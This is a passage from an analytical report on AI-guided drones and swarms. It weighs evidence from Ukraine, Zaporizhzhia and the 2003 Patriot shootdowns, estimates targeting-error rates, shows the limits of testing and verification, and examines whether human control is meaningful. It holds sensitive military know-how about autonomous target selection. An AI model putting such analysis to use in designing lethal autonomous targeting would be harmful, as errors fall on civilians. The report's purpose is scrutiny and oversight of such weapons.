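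Fedorov's statement is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's that Ukraine has used weapons that select their own targets, because he had run the ministry responsible and was talking about an official programme. Fedorov did not claim that the weapons had killed anyone.

### Why the Bakhmut test does not show a swarm

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the ten drones searched for, detected, identified, selected and engaged targets on their own, and people did only the assessment. The drones would therefore meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

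The accounts do not establish that the ten drones were a swarm. Small Wars Journal calls them one, but none of the accounts mentions the drones exchanging messages, dividing the ground between them or changing their plan after a loss. Ten drones that each flew up and down their own strip, independently of the others, could have left the same bodies and truck behind. Evidence of coordination might be a flight log showing that one drone broke off because another had already targeted the truck.

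This affects how far the case can serve as a precedent. Drones that do not coordinate hold no auction that could fail and cannot spread a false report among themselves. The test, if it happened, is evidence of what one drone can do alone, repeated ten times, but not of the additional risks of the forty aircraft.

### Guidance over the last few hundred metres

AI is usually used in the war for a narrower task, and the evidence for this is much better. An operator finds and marks a target, and software on the drone keeps it in view and steers towards it even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. At 25 metres per second, that distance takes 20 seconds to cover,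 during which a person may be unable to call off the attack.

CSIS found that automatic navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. It summarises this as three to four times the chance of success, which is cautious, since its figures imply 3.5 to eight times. A strike that used to need eight or nine drones now often needs one or two. CSIS also notes that the precision is not very high, because Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a hit.

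These are figures for reaching a target. They don't measure how often the drone was heading for the right one.

CSIS concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", that swarming had not gone beyond small experiments and that people still made the decisions to engage. It interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so its view deserves weight. But it defines autonomy strictly, as achieving goals in complex and unpredictable conditions, and a simple drone that dives at anything shaped like a truck might not qualify. The latest events in the study date from December 2024, and its conclusion about general practice in that period could be right even if the Bakhmut test took place.

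In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The report gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. It also omits failed strikes, so nobody can work out a success rate from it.

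The same announcement describes a test of seven manufacturers' drones. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Manufacturers needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven passed. This is a low standard, because a drone that hits only half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing. The published criteria also contain no penalty for locking on to the wrong vehicle.

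The ministry insists that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike", but how much that decision involves can vary. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, a soldier praises software that detects a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it, even when the operator may not see it. An operator who then approves the marked target has formally selected it, but is relying on the software's identification.

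### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station there, 14 kilometres behind the front. One missed and exploded against the wall of an apartment building, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) both set out the findings of a New York Times investigation published in August.

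The Times relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Their evidence has several parts, which differ a lot in strength:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and nobody detected radio signals from them. That makes a remote pilot very unlikely. It doesn't establish that the drones chose their targets, because a drone on a fixed route needs no antenna either, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

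- Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a small computer that sells from $249. It could run recognition software, but it could also just compare the ground below with stored pictures in order to navigate.

- The computer was not encrypted, so the specialists could read its code. They said that it listed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the strongest evidence, because it concerns target selection directly.

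All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although the reporters photographed the computers in two unexploded drones and Nvidia confirmed that the device was its product. Rzeczpospolita dates those two drones to earlier attacks, and Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The link between the code and the deaths therefore depends on the Ukrainian investigators' account.

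As with Bakhmut, some reports have made the claim sound more certain. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Hindustan Times and the headline of The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) leave out that condition.

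It is also unclear how much the drone chose. According to Meduza, an operator programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and pick an object there, such as a propane tank. According to the Hindustan Times, operators sent it to an area without designating a target. The drone missed, which makes the question harder to settle, because the point where it exploded does not show what it was aiming at. If Meduza's account is right, people chose the site and the software chose an aiming point within perhaps a hundred metres. The forty aircraft would be left a far larger choice, among 2,020 vehicles in 400 square kilometres.

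These accounts contain no evidence that the six drones coordinated. Without radio, they could have done so only by watching one another through their cameras, and nobody reports finding software for that. Six drones launched at the same petrol station would arrive together even without coordinating.

Reports on other Russian weapons are less complete. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* repeats Ukrainian intelligence findings on the V2U attack drone, which uses the same Nvidia computer for flight and target selection and navigates by comparing its camera images with stored terrain photographs. Nvidia modules have also been found in a version of the Shahed attack drone and in a cruise missile. A module is evidence that a weapon had computing power, but a reviewer needs the code to know how the weapon used it.

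UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (December 2026) reported that Rob Lee, an analyst at a US research institute, said Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv. He also said automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

### What only the logs could settle

According to the public record, small groups of drones have coordinated attacks on targets that people chose, as with Swarmer. Drones have also very probably chosen their own targets with nobody able to intervene, in Crimea and Zaporizhzhia and perhaps near Bakhmut. No public evidence shows a group doing both in combat, as the forty aircraft would have to.

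Secret cases may exist, and the known ones remain uncertain because the records that would settle them are missing. For Libya, a log of the drone's operating mode would show whether a Kargu-2 was searching for targets on its own or finishing an attack that an operator had begun. For Bakhmut, the stored images and match scores would show how the software classified each target, and a record of messages would show whether the drones had coordinated. Where a military says that a person approved each strike, the useful records are the time of the approval and the image the person was viewing.

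A drone that explodes on its target destroys the records in its memory, and without a communications link it cannot send a copy first. Small Wars Journal warns that these weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine intact computers because some warheads failed, and they could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to stop the enemy from copying it, so a captured Ukrainian drone would probably reveal much less.

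The forty aircraft can still exchange short messages when the base is out of reach. Before the weapon enters service, a buyer can therefore require each aircraft to send nearby aircraft a small image, the match score and the time whenever it is about to attack. If even one aircraft returned, it would bring back a record of strikes by the others.

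## Estimating targeting errors before use

Flight records can help explain a wrong strike afterwards, but a reviewer has to estimate in advance how often the forty aircraft would attack the wrong vehicle. Part of the estimate is simple arithmetic, which gives a higher rate than most people expect. The rest depends on whether the aircraft tend to make the same mistakes and how well a test in one place predicts errors in another.

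### Nineteen launchers and twenty other vehicles

Suppose the recognition software flags 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles (both rates are invented). It would flag 19 of the 20 launchers and 20 of the 2,000 other vehicles, so just over half of the 39 flagged vehicles would not be launchers. If each aircraft carries one warhead, the group has enough to attack all 39.

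The share of nominations that are correct is

sT / (sT + fN)

where s is the share of launchers that the software finds, T is the number of launchers, f is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate), and N is the number of other vehicles. With 200 launchers in the box instead of 20, the same software would make 190 correct nominations and 20 false ones, and 90 per cent would be right. With only two launchers, about 9 per cent would be right.

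A manufacturer can therefore mislead a buyer with a figure that is both excellent and accurate. If it tests the software on 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, it will get 950 correct nominations and 10 false ones, so 99 per cent of the nominations will be correct. A reviewer should ask for s and f separately. Radar engineers have long reported both, as the probabilities of detection and false alarm, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition by radar. Some tests don't measure f at all. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) points out that the usual measures for camouflage detectors assume that every picture contains a hidden object, so they cannot show how often a detector reports one that isn't there.

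The estimate also needs to specify whether the 1 per cent applies to each vehicle or to each look at a vehicle. If it applies to each look, and ten aircraft pass every vehicle during the mission with independent errors, the chance of at least one false report about a vehicle that is not a launcher is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 per cent. The group would then nominate about 190 such vehicles.

Designers can raise the match score that a vehicle needs to be nominated. With a stricter threshold, the system might find 80 per cent of launchers and flag only 0.1 per cent of other vehicles, which gives 16 correct nominations and 2 false ones and misses four launchers. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that looks for people from the air in search and rescue, sets the threshold once for each detector and set of images, using clean images, and keeps it for all 28 test conditions. A deployed system's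 threshold must be fixed before the mission, so a tester who readjusts it for fog or blur measures performance that the system won't achieve in the field.

### Asking a second aircraft to agree

A designer can require a second aircraft to inspect the vehicle and agree before the group attacks. If the two aircraft make mistakes independently, the second confirms 95 per cent of the 19 launchers, or about 18. It also confirms 1 per cent of the 20 false nominations, or 0.2, which amounts to one wrong vehicle in every five missions. The second inspection misses about one launcher, but it raises the share of targets that are launchers from about half to 99 per cent.

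If the second aircraft repeats half of the first one's false positives, about 10 false nominations remain, and only 64 per cent of the confirmed nominations are correct. A third aircraft may not help. If ten vehicles in the box look so much like launchers that every copy of the software misidentifies them, the third copy confirms the same ten and misses another launcher.

| Aircraft that must agree | Launchers confirmed | Other vehicles confirmed | Share correct |
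|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Two, independent errors | 18 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Two, half the false positives shared | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Three, the same ten vehicles fool all of them | 17 | 10 | 63% |

The last row would be too pessimistic if each copy failed at random on different vehicles, but there is some evidence that copies don't. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 13 variants of one image-recognition network on a standard collection of photographs. All 13 were wrong on 14.3 per cent of the pictures and all were right on 48.2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, very few pictures would have fallen into either group.

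### Why copies share their mistakes

Aircraft with identical software rarely receive identical images, but their images are very similar when they search at the same height, with the same type of camera, on the same hot afternoon. From above, a lorry's load of pipes looks much like a missile tube, and the sun has warmed both.

Training data is a less obvious cause of shared errors. If the designers had no pictures of pipe lorries, none of the forty aircraft has learned the difference, whatever angle it looks from. Buying a second kind of software may not solve this. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), networks of different designs trained on the same pictures shared more errors than two networks of one design trained on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that sixteen standard networks tended to fail on the same images despite large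 differences in design, and warned that combining them might help less than people hoped.

Voting can even make the result worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 language models. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, but the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, and that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Answering legal questions is very different from identifying lorries, but a quorum of aircraft, like a vote of language models, depends on the assumption that its members make errors independently.

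A reviewer can measure how much the two aircraft's errors overlap by checking what share of the first aircraft's false positives the second also flags. If the errors were independent, that share would be 1 per cent. To bring it closer to 1 per cent, a designer can pair an infrared camera with radar, train the two systems on separate data, and make the second aircraft approach from another side. These measures add weight, cost or time.

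Shared errors also make a single mission harder to predict. If false nominations average 20 per mission and occur independently, most missions would produce between about 11 and 29. But if almost all of them come from one model of pipe lorry, the number would depend on whether a construction firm has its depot in the search area.

### Tests in new places, in bad weather and under camouflage

Armed forces rarely publish the error rates of their recognition software, so the best public evidence comes from tests of research detectors. Most of these tests report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false reports. The score covers many confidence thresholds, whereas a weapon uses one, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 40 per cent of target nominations are wrong. A large drop in the score when conditions change is still a warning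 that error rates measured under the old conditions won't hold under the new ones.

Using a detector in another country can be enough to cause such a drop. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors to find cars and other small vehicles in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah with the same resolution. The detectors scored between 53 and 63, at least 25.7 points below the same types of detector trained on photographs of Utah. The New Zealand photographs mainly show urban cars on orderly roads, while the Utah photographs include sandy, rocky ground and many off-road vehicles.

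The team added artificial images of Utah to the training data, which raised the best detector's score to 75. About 30 per cent of that detector's reports were still wrong, although some of these may be boxes drawn slightly off a real car. Fang and colleagues had also chosen the threshold that worked best on the Utah test pictures, an advantage that *AegisBench* would rule out.

Infrared detectors have the same difficulty. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained on three collections of drone images. It scored 63.3 on test images from those collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar view, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. An armed aircraft that searches from 100 metres and then dives at a vehicle goes through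 much the same change of view just as it makes its last check.

When Eker and colleagues added real infrared training images from the two unfamiliar collections, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. A force that can film an area beforehand can therefore recover much of the loss, though filming is hard over enemy territory. The detector also had an easier task than the forty aircraft, because it only had to find vehicles of any kind.

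Camouflage can make it harder for a detector to tell one type of vehicle from another. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. These were mostly close-ups from ground level in which the vehicle was usually still easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was distinguishing similar types. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would find a camouflaged launcher from the air. Training with artificial camouflage raised the overall score to 69.9, but the score for multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to defeat several kinds of sensor, fell from 75.4 to 70.9.

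Bad weather may be less dangerous to bystanders. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested a drone detector on artificial scenes that differed only in weather. Snow lowered its score by 8.2 points, or by 12.2 on a stricter measure. Almost all of the drop came from missed drones, and the share of its reports that were false hardly changed in snow or fog. If launcher detectors behave the same way, snow would mainly let launchers escape.

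An unfamiliar set of recordings can instead raise the share of false reports. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) gives this share at one fixed threshold, the same quantity as in the launcher calculation. On one collection of thermal recordings, it was 3 per cent for a detector trained on that collection and 76 per cent after training on others. If 76 per cent applied to the forty aircraft, 19 correct nominations would come with about 60 false ones. The detectors were looking for small drones in the sky, so this is a poor forecast for lorries, but the results show that an error rate can rise twenty-five-fold without any change in the type of detector.

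### Failures that belong to the group

Some errors never appear when engineers test one aircraft at a time. A false track can gain credibility as it passes from one aircraft to another. Before any report, the odds that a given vehicle in the box is a launcher are 20 to 2,000, or 1 to 100. An aircraft reports a launcher in 95 per cent of cases when the vehicle is one and in 1 per cent when it is not, so one report multiplies the odds by 95, to 95 to 100, a probability of 49 per cent. If the software counts that report twice, it multiplies the odds by 95 again and calculates a probability of 99 per cent, which would be justified if there had been two independent inspections instead of one.

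*Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) describes how a report can travel round a loop back to its sender, or reach one aircraft by two routes, so that the aircraft counts the same information twice. Engineers call this rumour propagation, and *On Generalized Bayesian Data Fusion with Complex Models in Large Scale Networks* (2013) gives two remedies. The aircraft can track exactly where each piece of information came from, which is difficult in a network whose links keep changing. Or they can combine reports conservatively, as if some of the content might be old, which discards part of the new information.

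Labelling reports doesn't remove every hidden link. Dagan and Ahmed (2022) showed in *Conservative Filtering for Heterogeneous Decentralized Data Fusion in Dynamic Robotic Systems* that when robots discard old estimates to save memory, the estimates they keep can become dependent on one another in ways the robots don't monitor. The combined estimate may then be overconfident. Their cautious method avoided this overconfidence in a simulation of several robots tracking several targets.

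The aircraft may also count different numbers of objects. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes networks that give one object several labels, or several objects the same label. The aircraft may attack a launcher twice if it has two labels.

A lost link has a similar effect on a larger scale, because aircraft that cannot exchange bids may attack the same vehicle. Suppose that jamming splits the forty aircraft into two groups of twenty, that each aircraft has one warhead, and that both groups eventually nominate the same 39 vehicles. If each group picks 20 of them at random, they will both attack about ten vehicles, of which about five are not launchers. Their choices would probably overlap more if they used the same scoring formula. An aircraft that receives no report of the first strike may also mistake a burning wreck for a new target.

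Decoys also make confirmation by a second aircraft less reliable. An enemy builds a dummy launcher to match the target profile, so the 1 per cent rate for ordinary vehicles doesn't apply to it. If ten good dummies stand in the box and the software flags them as often as real launchers, two aircraft with otherwise independent errors will confirm about nine dummies along with the 18 launchers. The share of correct nominations falls from 99 to 66 per cent. A strike on a dummy wastes a warhead, and if the dummy is beside a farmhouse, the strike may also kill people for no military gain.

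The way the group moves could also affect targeting, since an aligned group tends to see each vehicle from one side, while a scattered one may have no second aircraft close enough to check. The group is most easily disturbed near the change from loose to aligned flight, which becomes sharper as the group grows. In Verdoucq and colleagues' simulations, an undisturbed group reached full alignment at a gain of about 0.1, but a group with an intruder needed about 0.3. A setting that looks stable in a quiet test may therefore leave the group unstable under attack.

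An enemy may try to cause such failures deliberately. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, found in simulation that one misled drone can disturb a whole swarm. Tests therefore need to include false as well as missing information.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a manufacturer reports n trials without a single wrong engagement. If the true rate of wrong engagements is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the record cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

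p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If each trial shows the software one vehicle that is not a launcher, 300 trials without a false positive are still compatible with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the rate that produced 20 false nominations. Reducing that to one false nomination per mission would require a rate of 0.05 per cent, and demonstrating that rate takes about 6,000 trials without a false positive. A single false positive in n trials raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Each manufacturer had three attempts in Ukraine's recent drone test, and even three error-free trials are compatible with a true error rate as high as 63 per cent.

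The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames of one lorry are much closer to one trial than to 300. Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame of one collection because neighbouring frames hardly differed. Fang and colleagues took their test pictures from areas not used for training, so that a detector could not score well by memorising a particular car park. Even with independent trials, the limit of 3/n applies only to conditions like those of the test. An error-free test in Utah is weak evidence about performance in New Zealand, and a software update may make earlier results irrelevant.

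For failures that involve the whole group, one trial is one mission with all forty aircraft. At one mission a day, 300 missions without such a failure would take ten months, and the failure rate could still be one mission in a hundred.

Engineers also can't test every situation. Forty aircraft form 780 pairs, and each pair either has a working radio link or doesn't. That allows 2⁷⁸⁰ patterns of links, or about 10²³⁵. Treating the aircraft as interchangeable still leaves at least 10¹⁸⁶, without counting differences in positions, fuel, weather or camera images. Most of these patterns surely lead to the same behaviour, but testers don't know in advance which ones lead to something different.

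### How far simulation, limits and proof can help

Engineers can reasonably reply that they design bridges by finding the arrangements of lorries that matter and building in safety margins, without testing every possible arrangement. For swarms, they can use simulation to look for the cases that matter, restrict what the group may do, and prove some properties mathematically.

In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated two swarms fighting each other, a group searching an area while losing members, and a group chasing scattered targets. They combined quantities such as speed, range and group size into ratios, and found that a large set of results often fell on a single curve. Some curves had sharp break points, where a small change in group size made the difference between success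 and failure. Often, no one could have predicted where these points lay from intuition or simple calculations. A tester who has such a curve can concentrate real flights near the break points instead of spreading them evenly.

However, the curves describe the models, and Clark and colleagues leave the comparison with real hardware to separate research. That comparison matters because, outdoors, Verdoucq and colleagues' drones did not change state where simulation had predicted. Clark and colleagues' simulations also measured how many attackers survived, how much area the group searched and how long it took to reach every target. They did not count attacks on the wrong object, because each simulated target was already labelled.

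Limiting the area and the number of attacks reduces the harm but doesn't make the software more accurate. If the forty aircraft may attack only five times and half of their nominations are false, they will still hit two or three wrong vehicles on average. A written rule for releasing weapons also makes testing easier. If release depends only on three reports, a position and a time, testers can check that rule without examining every way the swarm might fly.

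A rule that simple also suits formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a stated property for every input the model allows. Engineers could prove that no aircraft releases a weapon outside the box, after the two hours are up, or without reports from three different aircraft. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of error-free flights, because it covers all 10²³⁵ patterns of links without testing each one.

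The proof depends on its assumptions, though. If an aircraft's estimate of its position is wrong by a kilometre, the boundary it keeps to will be wrong by a kilometre too. Engineers also can't define "this is a launcher" as a property of pixels, as they can define "this position is inside the box". They can prove that three aircraft each reported a match, but they still have to test with real vehicles, in conditions like those where the aircraft will fly, to measure how often three matching reports describe a pipe lorry.

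## Testing whether human control is real

If the forty aircraft will make about 20 false nominations in a mission, the obvious remedy is to have a person check every nomination. Governments often promise that people will stay in control of weapons, but a reviewer learns little from the promise because officials can use the same words for a commander who sets a time limit before launch, a supervisor who watches a screen and an operator who approves every strike.

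### Where the demand came from

In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". A month later, *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, compared this promise with the defence ministry's own doctrine. The doctrine described an aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the rules of war. The ministry admitted that distinction and proportionality would be particularly difficult for a machine.

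Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and set three requirements. The people planning and carrying out an attack must have information about the area, the likely effects and why the system proposed a particular object. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. These people must also be accountable for the result. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. By that standard, the forty aircraft are no longer under meaningful human control once they attack without the link.

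In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must mean more than a person "pressing a button when instructed by a computer". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), presented the idea to CCW diplomats. Use of the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, but agreement on what it required lagged behind.

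In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory, starting from "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person controls an action if the process that produces it would respond to a good reason to act differently. For example, a driver who would brake for a child is in control of the car even if no child appears.

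They drew two conditions for human control from this. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, tracing, is that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper moral understanding of those actions.

According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends on how closely the system's behaviour changes with the reasons and goals of the people controlling it, and not mainly on a physical connection such as a steering wheel or a radio order. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a Dutch report on swarms in disaster response, divides tracking into representing the relevant facts and responding to people's values and changing instructions. The forty aircraft could fail at either. If a bus stops beside a launcher, their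 software may be unable to represent that fact. If the two sides agree a ceasefire, news of it will not reach the aircraft while the link is jammed.

Tracing is harder for a swarm than for a single weapon. One engineer may understand the auction, another the recognition software, and the commander the valley. Quite possibly none of them knows what the group will do if it splits in two.

The two accounts can give opposite answers. An operator who approves every nomination without looking has taken the positive action that Article 36 asks for, but his approval does not track any reasons for or against the strike. A weapon with no operator during its flight could in principle satisfy both of the philosophers' conditions, though its sensors would have to detect far more than a vehicle's shape.

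### Questions for a particular swarm

A judge can turn these ideas into questions that designers and commanders should be able to answer with evidence:

- What does the operator learn about a nominated vehicle beyond the software's label and score?
- What do the aircraft do if he refuses, and what do they do if he doesn't answer?
- How many false nominations does he refuse in tests?
- Which changes on the ground would make the aircraft hold their fire?
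- Can anyone alter or stop the mission while the link is down?
- Who can predict how the group behaves after it splits or loses half its members, and did the commander hear from that person?

Testers can easily measure refusals by mixing known false nominations with real ones and counting how many of the false ones the operator approves. A record of 39 approvals out of 39 is no evidence of control unless someone also knows how many of those nominations the operator should have refused.

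### Six seconds for each vehicle

If the link does work, and the 39 nominations arrive within four minutes because the aircraft have reached a busy road together, a single operator has about six seconds for each one (240 ÷ 39). That is enough time to read a label and glance at a picture.

If a proper look takes 30 seconds, the 39 nominations require 1,170 seconds. Dividing by 240 seconds gives 4.9, so the base needs five operators. Five are enough only if the work arrives evenly and nobody stops to ask a colleague about a doubtful lorry. A lone operator who spent 30 seconds on each nomination would finish after nineteen and a half minutes. The last vehicle in his queue would have waited at least a quarter of an hour, long enough for a launcher to drive ten kilometres.

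The time matters because it affects how many false nominations the operators catch. Suppose that five careful operators reject 16 of the 20 false nominations, along with two real launchers by mistake. The aircraft then attack 17 launchers and four other vehicles, so 81 per cent of the strikes are correct. If one hurried operator rejects only two false nominations, the aircraft attack 19 launchers and 18 other vehicles, so 51 per cent of the strikes are correct, which is hardly better than with no operator. Both missions have a human in the loop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes more generally that involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective, particularly when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

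Even the careful operators may do worse than this if they see only the image that misled the software, because a lorry carrying pipes can also fool a person when photographed from directly above. A side view, or film of where the lorry came from, would help them more than another 30 seconds with the same picture.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence on supervising a large swarm comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held its final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Oregon State University, where Adams works, announced that one person could supervise more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload.

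The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and assigned whole tasks, such as watching a building. A central program could choose suitable vehicles, which then planned their own routes. The vehicles depended on that program and a mobile-phone network for orders, so the group was not decentralised in this report's sense.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned these into a workload estimate every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates reached that level, or about 3 per cent. During the 35 minutes when important visitors were watching, the share was 16 per cent. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds and came the next day, while the network kept failing. All 39 nominations in the example would have arrived within that time. A low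 average over many hours therefore does not rule out that the operator is overloaded when the approvals are due.

There are other reasons to be careful with the result. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017. The commanders' task was mostly visual, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual part of the workload with a model of one person supervising one aircraft. On the visitors' day, one commander sent out 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones to the pool. Two commanders shared the shift with the most real vehicles.

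The "one person" also had help from colleagues, who changed batteries, watched for hazards and told the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another OFFSET paper, describes a human team made up of a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitors the swarm's condition, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander in that team does not direct the swarm personally.

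For lethal decisions, the main limitation is that nobody had to recognise a target. The organisers put up printed square tags, and a vehicle that read one looked up whether it stood for an enemy, a civilian or something else. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with real recognition errors might increase the commander's workload. An operator approving strikes needs live video, but they also report that it had been of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles were often out of contact.

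The commanders could manage so many vehicles because they left the details to software. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to pick them himself. Approving each attack would require the same kind of detailed work, with lives at stake. So although the OFFSET result is good evidence that one person can direct a large group's tasks, it does little to show that the same person could check its targets.

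The link caused trouble even without an enemy. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. An aircraft at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in half a minute, so a supervisor with such a display might try to veto a strike that has already happened.

In a newer laboratory study, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flocking by Reynolds's rules. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips made no clear difference to accuracy. People were less accurate when the number rose by eight than when it stayed the same, and more accurate when it fell by eight. After a small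 reduction, they generally rated their workload the same as or higher than they did for a group of the same size that had not just shrunk.

The participants were members of the public working online, and the effects were modest. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring. The experiment also involved no decisions about attacks. But jamming would produce this kind of jump. A supervisor who has been watching eight aircraft may suddenly see twenty-four when the link recovers, along with a queue of nominations from the period when he saw nothing.

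### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft while Patriot crews were at the controls. Patriot's software classifies objects by how they move on radar. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radar missile, and its operators fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had trained on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not practised identifying false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed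 too. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The second case, on 2 April, involved a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot also died. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. In his later book *Army of None*, Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the officer had in effect approved the attack without knowing it.

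People therefore took part in both attacks but did not control what mattered in either. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado took a positive action without adequate information. The officer in the second case misunderstood what her system would do next, which is a failure of tracing.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. Both made sense for defending against a mass missile attack. But Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, Patriot was likely to hit one eventually, even if its errors were very rare.

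Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes operators with limited knowledge and little time who tend to passively accept what the system proposes. It would be a little unfair to blame the Tornado shootdown on bias alone, because the screen was most of the evidence the crew had and a real missile might have killed them. A supervisor of the forty aircraft would risk less by refusing a strike, since a wrong refusal would spare a launcher without immediately endangering him. His commander may take wrong refusals more seriously, so a reviewer should find out what happens to operators who refuse too often.

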